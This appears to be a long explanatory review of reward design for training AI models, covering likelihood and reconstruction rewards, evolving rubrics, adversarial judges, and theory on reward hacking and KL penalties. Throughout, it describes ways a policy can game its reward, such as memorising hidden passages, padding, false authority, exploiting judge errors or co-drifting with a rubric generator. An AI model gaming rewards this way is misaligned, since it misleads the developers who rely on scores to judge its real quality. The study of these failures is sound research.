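A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5 percent. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05 percent, 0.5 for 0.05 to 1 percent, 0.9 for 1 to 2 percent, and 1 for 2 percent or more. The thresholds are this low because one plan can help only a little in predicting thousands of particular words. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the predictions 0.06 percent worse on average.

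The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. To test the result, Gurung and Lapata had people who work in creative writing compare chapters that the generator wrote from different plans or no plan. The estimated probability that they preferred a chapter based on the trained policy's plan was 76.5 percent against a chapter written without a plan, and 64.7 percent against one based on the untrained model's plan. Each estimate rests on about 20 comparisons with one judgement each, so the second could easily be due to chance. The chapters did not become longer, so padding does not explain the preference.

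Training the generator directly on the same chapters worked much worse. It overfitted and repeated itself, and readers preferred the chapters from the trained plans with a probability of 90 percent. Over 60 comparisons, Gurung and Lapata also found a rank correlation of 0.33 between human preference and the improvement in perplexity, on which the reward is based. This correlation is weak, so a plan can raise the reward considerably without leading to a chapter that people like better.

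### Long answers and disappearing reasoning

A larger comparison was less encouraging. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long answers. The model reasons first, and its reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on proofs. Lower perplexity is better, and reasoning length includes formatting tokens.

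| Training | Perplexity of the reference proofs | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Reward: probability of the proof | 3.62 | 470 |
| Reward: log-probability of the proof | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitation of the proofs, without reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

Plain probability fails as a reward because long answers are extremely improbable. The untrained model gives the proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token, so a 300-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-168}$. If some reasoning makes the proof a million times as likely, the reward rises to $10^{-162}$, which is still practically zero. With log-probability as the reward, the same improvement raises it by 13.8, so the policy can learn from it.

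The log-probability reward improved the predictions only as much as imitation did, and the reasoning it was supposed to train almost disappeared. On short mathematics problems, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the untrained model, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower probability of the right answer, so training initially favours short reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short reasoning preserved the length but made the predictions worse.

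Another possible cause is that Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method also trains the model directly to predict the answer, which it can learn to do without reasoning. Gurung and Lapata keep their generator fixed, so their model can increase its reward only by writing a better plan. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues first taught the model to answer after reasoning, it kept reasoning and still did no better than imitation. They note that other researchers beat imitation with a similar reward after about ten times as much training.

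Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the long answers only by perplexity, and no person or judge compared their quality. Their results cast doubt on whether this reward teaches useful reasoning about long answers with moderate compute, but they do not show whether readers would find the answers better or worse.

### Rebuilding the original from the output

Reconstruction rewards do score what the policy writes. He and colleagues describe DuPO, which pairs a task with its reverse. The model does the task, then tries to recover the original input from its own output, and the reward is the quality of the reconstruction. Suppose the task is to translate the leaflet into French. If the model can recover the warning about a numb arm from the French, the translation probably contained it. If the French omits the warning, the model has to guess, and the reward falls.

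The original leaflet is a fixed check, but the policy controls the text in between. It could leave the leaflet in English and get a perfect reconstruction without translating anything. A program can detect the wrong language, but subtler exploits are harder to catch. For example, a word-for-word translation that sounds terrible in French may be easier to reverse than a graceful one.

The approach suits tasks that should preserve information. A summary should leave some out, and a reward for reconstruction would push the model to keep too much. For advice, there may be nothing worth reconstructing. A model could recover the question about a sore neck from any answer that repeats it, even if the advice is dangerous.

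### Progress in videos

In robotics, unlabelled video can teach a reward model what progress looks like. In a video of someone successfully opening a drawer, later frames are usually closer to the goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a model to look at two frames and predict how far apart they are:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the positions of the frames and $T$ is the number of frames in the video. In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 45 is 0.25, and the distance from frame 45 back to frame 20 is −0.25. During reinforcement learning, the model looks at each pair of consecutive frames from the robot's own attempt, and its prediction is the reward for that step.

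Liu and colleagues compare TimeRewarder with two similar methods. Rank2Reward learns only which of two frames comes first, not how far apart they are. PROGRESSOR estimates where a frame lies between a starting picture and a picture of the goal, and they say it considers only forward progress. Training on reversed pairs gives TimeRewarder some protection against a robot collecting points by repeating a movement, as the boat in CoastRunners did by going in circles. If the robot earns 0.1 for opening the drawer slightly, it should lose 0.1 for closing it again.

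With 100 videos for each of ten simulated tasks, the trained robots succeeded almost every time on nine of the tasks. They did better than robots trained with the benchmark's hand-written rewards. But Liu and colleagues added a second reward for completing the task, which they suggest could come from human annotation or a vision-language model. If people judged whether the robot's attempts succeeded, their judgments would be human labels. The second reward also discourages gaming, because a robot that only appears to make progress never receives it.

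The videos are a weaker check than the hidden chapter. The robot cannot change the videos used to train the reward model, but it produces every frame the model later receives. It may reach positions that never appear in the videos, where the model's predictions could be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier method, which rewarded robots when a video model assigned high probability to their frames, suffered from reward hacking.

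Tasks that move back and forth are also a problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and withdraws. The hand in front of the drawer looks the same on the way in, four steps before the end, as on the way out, one step before the end. A model that sees single frames can only average the two and estimate 2.5 steps both times. If the reward is the drop in estimated distance, the five correct steps earn 2.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 2.5. Two correct steps lose points, and a robot that reaches for the drawer and stops still gets half the total reward. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the model several recent frames so that it can tell the two moments apart. Editing an essay raises the same difficulty, because a writer who deletes a bad page may seem to be going backwards.

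A program can also generate questions about a video along with their answers, as in the pretext task that prepared TRIMMER's network. It might shuffle clips from the video and ask the policy for the original order. GRPO could then reward the policy's answers by comparing them with the true order. Current models may have something to learn from this task, since Liu and colleagues found that vision-language models ordered shuffled frames too inconsistently for their answers to make good rewards. But a policy could rely on a clock or a scoreboard in the picture and learn little about the events. Even without such shortcuts, putting clips in order is a different skill from explaining what happened in them.

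### Ways to raise the likelihood without better reasoning

A policy can't edit a hidden passage, but it may have memorized it. If the policy was trained on the leaflet, it can write "your arm feels numb" in its reasoning. The probability of the passage then approaches 1 and the reward approaches 7.8, more than twice what reasoning A received. Gurung and Lapata used books published in 2024 or later to reduce this risk. Memorization is much harder to rule out with the enormous collections of web text that make the approach attractive, because a model may have seen much of that text in pretraining.

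*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a policy that rewrites questions so that another model can solve them more easily. The policy loses reward if the rewrite makes the known answer much more likely, because the rewrite may give away the answer. RLP would reward the same gain in likelihood. Both choices can be sensible, but likelihood alone does not distinguish a helpful explanation from a leaked answer.

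Imitating style is another way to score well. Gurung and Lapata give their full reward for a 2 percent improvement in perplexity, which is a gain of only about 0.02 in log-probability per token, or about 60 over a chapter of 3,000 tokens. A plan that included an upcoming plot twist could achieve this by raising the probability of ten crucial words from 0.002 to 0.8 each. A plan that described the author's style as short sentences in the past tense could also achieve it, if this made every word slightly easier to predict. Both plans would get the same reward, although only the first shows any understanding of the story.

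*OPERA* (2026) tries to close two smaller loopholes. It rewards each step of self-correction that makes a reference answer more likely, but ignores the size of the gain, so random jumps in probability bring no extra reward. It also limits the reward a policy can get by adding steps. Neither measure would stop a policy from recalling the reference answer or imitating its style.

The model that computes the probabilities can also be a weak point. Gurung and Lapata keep it frozen, but in RLP the same network writes the reasoning and predicts the token, so each update changes the scorer too. The text remains an outside check, but the network could learn to respond to phrases in its own reasoning that a human reader would find uninformative.

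### When a good answer differs from the hidden one

Even a policy that uses no tricks learns to predict what someone wrote, which is not always what it should write. Suppose a doctor's reply about a sore neck recommends a heat pack, but the policy's reasoning favors gentle exercises. Both may be good advice, but the reasoning makes the doctor's words less likely, so it gets a negative reward. Over many replies, the policy learns which advice is common. Majority voting has a similar problem, except that its majority consists of the policy's own samples rather than human authors.

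*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution by scoring the reasoning against several equivalent reference answers and keeping the best result. This works if the alternatives are different ways of writing the same answer, such as 0.5 and one half. But nobody could list every good reply about a sore neck, and a reply that suggests a heat pack is not equivalent to one that suggests exercises.

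The quality of the source text matters just as much. The policy gets the same reward for predicting bad advice on a web page as for predicting good advice, so it may learn to reason like whoever wrote the page. Gurung and Lapata avoided most of this problem by using published novels. In their early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapter to anything the models wrote, so moving closer to the real chapter was a reasonable goal. If a policy already writes better than its sources, the same reward would push it toward worse writing.

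The likelihood reward also does not score finished chapters or replies. Gurung and Lapata's program scores a plan by how well it predicts the author's chapter, and the generator writes its own chapter only after training. The policy therefore cannot raise its reward through padding or flattery in the final text, which is an advantage over using a judge. But if the generator turns a good plan into a dull or contradictory chapter, the reward does not change, and the developer finds out only when someone reads it.

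## The case for a reward that changes as the model learns

A rubric written before training covers only the faults its author expected. Suppose that after a few hundred steps, every answer about the sore neck lists the warning signs and gives practical advice. All the answers score 1, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. If the policy has meanwhile started to cite invented studies, which no criterion covers, the reward does nothing to stop it. Supporters of a changing reward would check the latest answers and add a criterion against invented studies before the habit spreads.

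The case for changing the reward as the model learns applies to any fixed proxy. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that adapts to fixed tasks and feedback can improve only as far as those allow. The paper draws an analogy to the Red Queen effect in biology, in which a species must keep adapting because the species around it do.

There is some evidence that fixed rubrics become less useful as a model trains. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's writing before and after 120 steps of training with fixed rubrics for each prompt. When the judge used a checklist, the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the share of groups whose answers all scored the same rose from 19 to 53 percent. When the judge scored the criteria on a continuous scale, that share fell from 50 to 34 percent. A finer scale can therefore keep a reward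 useful for longer, even if the criteria stay the same.

### Adding criteria from the latest answers

Online Rubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with a rubric and adds criteria during training. At each step, a strong outside model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and writes criteria that capture the differences in quality. A program removes duplicates and adds the rest to a pool the judge uses from then on. If one answer about the sore neck cites a real guideline and another cites an invented study, the outside model might write a criterion about made-up sources.

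DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing long research reports, introduced evolving rubrics, which can lose criteria as well as gain them. In the version that Li and colleagues built for comparison, a model adds criteria after each round of answers, and a program drops those on which the answers no longer differ much. This keeps the rubric short, but it could also remove a criterion because the policy has learned to meet it. For example, once no answer cites invented studies, every answer scores the same on the criterion against them, so the program would drop it and the policy could go back to inventing studies.

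Neither method did well as a baseline in later work. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Online Rubrics and got 37.7 percent on the hard cases of HealthBench, compared with 38.3 percent using physicians' fixed rubrics. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Online Rubrics scored 8.0 percent, well below the untrained model's 22.5. Li and colleagues found that DR Tulu's method did about as well as one fixed rubric on both writing and roleplay. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the results are weak evidence of how well the original systems work.

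### Training the rubric writer

A developer can also train a model to write the rubrics, and reward it for rubrics that help the policy learn. In EvoRubrics, the rubric generator and the policy share one Qwen3 model, whose original weights stay frozen. Each has its own adapter, a small set of added weights.

1. The policy writes four answers to a question, and the generator writes four rubrics for it.
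2. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, which gives 16 scores.
3. Each answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics, and GRPO updates the policy.
4. Each rubric receives a reward of its own, and GRPO updates the generator.

The rubric's reward is the average of four terms. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ under rubric $j$, $\bar{S}_j$ the rubric's average score and $M$ the number of answers, the discrimination term is the standard deviation

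$$r_j^{\mathrm{disc}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(S_{ij} - \bar{S}_j\right)^2}$$

A rubric that gives the four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 earns 0.29 on this term, and one that gives them all 1 earns 0. A rubric that ranks the answers in the wrong order, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, also earns 0.29. The diversity term does not correct this, because it only rewards criteria that differ in meaning.

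The other two terms therefore use the physicians' rubrics as a reference. For the alignment term, the judge rates how similar the new rubric is to the physicians' rubric for that question. For the constructiveness term, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the reward is the average improvement in their scores under the physicians' rubric.

Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the physicians' rubrics. It drops the alignment term and measures the improvement with the generated rubric itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions, with rubrics written by models, and FollowBench measures how often answers meet every constraint in their instructions. All reinforcement learning runs started from the model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1.

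| Training | HealthBench, hard cases | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of answers by DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics, with physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics, without them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

With the anchor, EvoRubrics beat the physicians' fixed rubrics on all three tests. The lead was smaller with Qwen3-8B, which scored 42.3 on HealthBench with EvoRubrics and 38.3 with the fixed rubrics. Some of the lead doesn't come from adaptation, because a version whose generator was never trained also beat the fixed rubrics on HealthBench. Averaging over four rubrics might explain part of that version's advantage. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the HealthBench answers in both training and testing, which may inflate the scores.

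Ding and colleagues describe the version without physicians' rubrics as free of any external supervision, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still made every judgement. The model trained this way improved a great deal on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but on the other two tests it scored below both the untrained model and the imitation model it had started from.

### Changing the rubric only when it fails

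If all the answers to a question score alike, a new rubric helps only if the answers actually differ. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that checks this first. A single model, Qwen3-8B, is both policy and rubric generator, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B is the judge. When the scores for a group of answers differ enough, the policy learns from them as usual. When they don't, a program measures how similar the answers are in wording and meaning. It discards groups of near-copies. If the answers vary, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

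Once high and nearly identical scores become common, training switches from the policy to the generator. The generator writes eight rubrics for each stored question, and the judge scores the stored pair under each one. If $y^+$ is the answer that scored higher under the old rubric, $y^-$ the one that scored lower and $m_{\mathrm{old}}$ the old gap between them, a new rubric $R$ earns

$$r(R) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{J(y^+;R) - J(y^-;R)}{\max(|m_{\mathrm{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

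where $J$ is the judge's score and clip limits the result to between −1 and 1. Suppose the old scores were 0.82 and 0.80. A rubric that changes them to 0.75 and 0.71 earns 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. One that reverses them earns −0.8. When this reward stops improving, training returns to the policy.

After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 percent on eight tests. EvoLM, an earlier method that switches between training the policy and the generator every 50 steps, averaged 71.3, and fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 averaged 71.0. The timing of the switches seems to matter, because RACE averaged only 71.3 with fixed phases. But all eight tests have checkable answers, in subjects such as arithmetic, programming and general knowledge, so the results show that the method can improve reasoning, but not that it improves essays or advice.

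Chen and colleagues also found that changing a rubric does not guarantee useful scores. When they trained with EvoLM's fixed schedule, 27 to 32 percent of groups had identical scores up to step 800, and 44 percent did at step 1,000. With RACE, the figure stayed around 24 percent, still a large share of the training questions.

### Revising the whole scoring system

Sometimes a reward uses the right criteria but combines them badly. If avoiding made-up sources is one of ten equally weighted criteria, an essay that invents sources but meets the other nine still scores 0.9. Li and colleagues tested several scoring methods on 20 pieces of writing that claimed false authority. The pieces averaged 0.96 with a checklist, 0.71 on a continuous scale, and 0.42 when points were deducted for each flaw.

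EvoRS therefore allows changes to the criteria, the method of scoring and the way the scores are combined. It starts with one fixed rubric and repeats this procedure:

1. The policy trains for five steps, while a program records its answers and how each part of the scoring system rated them.
2. GPT-5.4, acting as designer, reads the record and looks for rewarded tricks, faults that the scores ignore, and scores that are too similar to learn from.
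3. If it finds a problem, it proposes several limited changes.
4. A program scores the same recent answers with the current system and with each proposed one.
5. The proposal that best fixes the problem without upsetting the scores of sound answers becomes the new system. If none is better, the old system stays.

At step 15 of one writing run, pieces with leftover placeholders and word-count tags were getting high rewards, so the designer added a check for such faults that multiplies the rest of the reward by a number no greater than 1. If that number is 0.4, an essay that would have scored 0.9 gets 0.36. At step 60, the designer proposed penalising text more consistently for mixing writing systems, but the new penalty still worked erratically and also hit ordinary technical writing, so the old reward stayed in place.

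Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps on 944 writing prompts, and separately on 5,000 roleplay prompts. A frozen Qwen3.5-27B scored its outputs during training. Three other models, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, rated the final quality out of 100.

They measured gaming separately from quality. The hacking rate for writing is the share of outputs with false authority, claims to have met the requirements, or one visible quality pursued at the expense of the rest. For roleplay, it is the share of the model's turns padded with generic drama. The coverage failure rate is the share of outputs with a serious fault that a reward might not penalize. Examples are leftover placeholders or the wrong kind of document in writing, and taking control of the user's character in roleplay. The table gives both rates in percent.

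| Reward | Writing: quality | Hacking | Coverage failures | Roleplay: quality | Hacking | Coverage failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7 | 27.8 | 60.9 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8 | 21.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 22.0 |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0 | 23.9 | 59.6 | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 19.9 | 65.7 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

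The roleplay result is the best evidence for a changing reward. EvoRS improved the policy by almost 5 points, while every other method left it slightly worse than it was before training. EvoRS also reduced repetition, which can be counted without a judge. Repeated sentences made up 7.0 percent of the untrained model's dialogues, 15.8 percent after training with fixed rubrics for each prompt, and 1.1 percent after EvoRS.

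EvoRS improved writing quality only slightly over the fixed rubrics for each prompt, leading by less than half a point, with 502 comparisons won and 463 lost. The difference in hacking is much larger, but the measure could miss new tricks that a policy learned during training. Li and colleagues drew up their lists of faults from the untrained model's outputs before comparing the methods. This prevented them from choosing faults that favored EvoRS, but a new trick would count only if it fit one of the existing categories.

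Li and colleagues tested whether the reward needed to change during training, or whether GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than the policy, had simply designed a better reward. They used the finished scoring system unchanged from the first step of training. Roleplay quality fell from 65.7 to 60.6, and hacking rose from 5.3 to 7.2 percent. In writing, quality fell by only 0.7 points, and hacking fell from 6.5 to 5.4 percent. Changing the reward during training helped with roleplay, but a good reward fixed from the start might do nearly as well for writing.

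### Training a judge against an opponent

Developers can also train the reward model on answers designed to fool it. The idea goes back to generative adversarial networks (2014), in which one network makes fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applied the idea to models that check each step of a mathematical solution.

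One copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker, takes a correct step and tries to introduce an error that another copy, the reward model, will miss. The attacker gets 1 point if the reward model misses the error, 0 if it catches it, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 point for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The two copies take turns learning, so the errors become subtler as the reward model improves. Half of the reward model's training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier attackers, so that it keeps catching the earlier kinds of error.

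The resulting reward model then helped larger models choose their next step. With three of these models, average accuracy was 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than with the best earlier reward model in the main comparison. (For a fourth, the reported averages imply a gain of 12.6 points, which must be a mistake, because the largest gain on any single test was 6.4.)

The game works because a program checks whether each altered step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. No such program exists for advice. If the attacker changes "see a doctor if your arm feels numb" to "see a doctor if your arm tingles", the game needs another way to judge whether the advice got worse. Using the reward model as the judge would leave its own mistakes undetected, and using another model could teach the reward model that model's mistakes.

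### How generator and policy can drift together

Without an outside check, a rubric generator and a policy can both improve their rewards by agreeing on criteria that matter to nobody. The version of EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics shows how this could happen. Part of the generator's reward is

$$r_j^{\mathrm{self}} = \bar{S}_j^{\mathrm{revised}} - \bar{S}_j$$

where $\bar{S}_j$ is again the average score of the policy's answers under rubric $j$, and $\bar{S}_j^{\mathrm{revised}}$ is the average after the policy has revised them with that rubric as a guide. Suppose the rubric demands that every answer end with a motto. Few answers do at first, but the policy can easily add one when told to, so the rubric earns a large reward for improvement. It also earns some for discrimination as long as a few answers already end with a motto. The policy then learns to write mottos, and the generator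 has to find another easy demand. The frozen judge can't prevent this, because each time it says that an answer ends with a motto, it is right.

Ding and colleagues report a milder drift. They tested the generator's rubrics on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Without the physicians' rubrics, accuracy rose from 29 to 54 percent on pairs about safety but fell from 54 to 45 percent on pairs about following instructions. They attribute this to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data. Even with the physicians' rubrics, overall accuracy was only 51.9 percent, barely better than guessing.

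Individual rubrics can also go wrong. During training, EvoRubrics wrote one for a question about which signs of severe throat swelling need urgent treatment. It deducted 7 points for listing medical signs such as stridor (noisy breathing caused by a narrowed airway) and 5 points for avoiding medical terminology. It also deducted 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, which a medical answer should contain. The positive criteria added up to 32 points, so leaving out those instructions would have raised an answer's score by 0.19. Averaging over four rubrics reduces the damage from one bad one, and a single example does not show how often this happens.

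RACE has a different weakness. Its generator learns to separate two answers in the order the old rubric ranked them, even if their scores differed by only 0.02 and a judge with 1.7 billion parameters had put them in the wrong order. If the scores were equal, an arbitrary rule decides which answer counts as better, and the generator is then rewarded for finding reasons to prefer that answer.

Shared weights make all of this harder to notice. If a model hasn't learned that a numb arm is a warning sign, it will leave that out of both its answers and its rubrics. Using separate adapters, as EvoRubrics does, does not add the missing knowledge. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that training both roles from one model could amplify shared biases. EvoRS avoids this problem by using different models as policy, judge and designer, although those models may still share some gaps.

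### What can hold a changing reward in place

Anchoring has the best support, because Ding and colleagues tested EvoRubrics with and without it. The physicians' rubrics raised its results by only 2.6 points on HealthBench, but by about 19 points on each of the other two tests in the table. This comparison changed two parts of the generator's reward at once, so it does not show which mattered more. The anchor is also expensive, since physicians wrote a rubric for every training question. A short list of permanent criteria, such as a ban on invented sources, would cost much less, but none of these experiments tested whether it would be enough.

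Comparing each proposed change with the current reward also helps. When Li and colleagues removed the selection among candidates from EvoRS, hacking in writing rose from 6.5 to 10.8 percent and roleplay quality fell from 65.7 to 62.5. Removing the option to reject every candidate instead lowered hacking in writing slightly, to 5.4 percent, but raised it in roleplay from 5.3 to 8.0 percent.

EvoRubrics, RACE and EvoRS all keep the judge frozen, which prevents it from learning to approve whatever the policy writes. No experiment compared a frozen judge with one trained alongside the policy, so it is unclear how much freezing helps. Chen and colleagues checked whether RACE's rubrics worked only with its small judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rubrics still identified the better answer more often than EvoLM's did, 62.2 versus 57.9 percent of the time on one test and 65.7 versus 63.4 percent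 on another.

Outside evaluators can reveal drift after it has happened. All three of Li and colleagues' final judges ranked EvoRS first in both writing and roleplay. This makes it unlikely that the policy had merely learned the preferences of the model that scored it in training, but all three judges are language models and may share biases. People labelled only 60 outputs, to check the hacking audit. The choice of test also matters. EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics would have looked like a clear success on HealthBench alone, and only the other tests showed where the policy had got worse.

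A changing reward needs such tests more than a fixed one does, because its own scores no longer show progress. If the average score falls from 0.9 at step 50 to 0.6 at step 500, the policy may have gotten worse or the rubric may have gotten harder. Rescoring old answers with the new rubric would put old and new scores on the same scale, but it would not show whether the new rubric is any good. A developer could test with a fixed set of criteria that neither the policy nor the generator ever trains on. If the developer also uses this set to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, it gradually becomes another target.

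A reward can spread scores widely and still fail to improve the policy. In Li and colleagues' roleplay experiment, DR Tulu's method produced more than twice as much score variance among answers to the same prompt as EvoRS did. This gave GRPO plenty of differences to learn from, but the policy still ended up slightly worse than before training.

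## The case for limiting how hard any proxy is optimised

Revising a reward during training repairs only the flaws that someone notices. Supporters of limited optimisation assume that some flaws will always remain. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan write in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that proxy rewards for complex tasks are nearly always misspecified in practice. If they are right, safety depends less on perfecting the reward than on how hard training optimises the policy for it. The argument applies equally to rewards based on judges, rubrics, the policy's own confidence and hidden passages.

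A flawed score can still be useful if it is optimised only lightly. Among the answers a model ordinarily writes about a sore neck, those with higher rubric scores are probably better on average. The score becomes unreliable mainly for unusual answers, which the model starts to write only after a lot of training. A developer who stops training before then keeps most of the improvement and avoids most of the gaming.

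### When a proxy is safe to push without limit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies need no such limit. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards a policy earns under each. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one can never lower the other, whatever route training takes.

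Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. The proxy can then rise only if the robot cleans more of the attic and bedroom, and that gain at least offsets any loss of the kitchen. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, because it would score cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

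The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy the same. A proxy that is safe to optimise without limit is therefore either useless or equivalent to the true reward.

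The condition is demanding because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for what it does, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a judge scores them 1, 0.6 and 0, which is the correct order. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets 0.6 from the judge, but its true reward is 0.5. A policy that gives the best answer 55 percent of the time and the worst 45 percent averages 0.55 on both measures. The judge therefore scores the first policy higher, although the second is better.

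The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score well, or only those that act almost without randomness. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does avoid it. Skalse and colleagues show that for any such list, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward, though their result doesn't tell a developer which one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a technical condition on how the policies differ. Language models fall between the sets the theorem covers and finite lists, because their probabilities vary continuously but a network cannot produce every possible combination of them. The theory for such sets is incomplete.

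The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with three answers, both rewards are highest for a policy that always gives the best answer, so training to this optimum would do no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward for a reference policy, but the best policy under the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. Suppose the reference policy is a robot that cleans each room half the time, averaging 1.5 rooms. The best policy for the proxy that ignores the kitchen cleans at least two, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition.

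The theorem therefore shows that harm is possible under almost any proxy, but not that it is likely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent it by restricting the possible policies or controlling optimisation, or do without rewards. They also recommend using a learned reward to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

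The usual way to control optimisation is to penalise KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether this is enough. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the error in its score. The result depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

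$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose a bug in the scoring program gives a million points to a string that the starting model writes once in 100 million answers. A policy that learns to write it once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01, because its other answers are the same as before. A KL penalty with any ordinary weight would barely offset that gain, and the answers would be no better than the starting model's.

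Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true quality is not heavy-tailed, it stays close to its starting level in these policies. The theorem doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also analysed optimisation that keeps only the answers scoring above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, this method also fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

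A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure. The rubric formula from the first section never gives more than 1, so no bug in a judge's verdicts could be worth a million points. But a cap can cause a new error when the real stakes have no limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward didn't count them.

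The theory is much more favorable if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. If true quality is also unbounded, the best policy under a KL penalty improves without limit as the penalty gets weaker. But this is a weak argument for the penalty, because the developer would do best with hardly any.

Errors that depend on quality are the difficult case. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution, and the judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. The judge is still right on average at every level of quality. But nearly all the highest scores go to ordinary answers with large errors in their favour, so selecting more strictly by score never raises true quality much beyond one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues use a case like this to show that light-tailed,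 unbiased errors are not enough.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model appeared roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger reward model overrated. A policy that included the best sequence in 1 percent of its answers would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in reward, a small gain for so much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of possible texts, so a worse flaw may exist. But the result suggests that ordinary overoptimisation comes from errors that depend on quality rather than from rare, extremely high scores.

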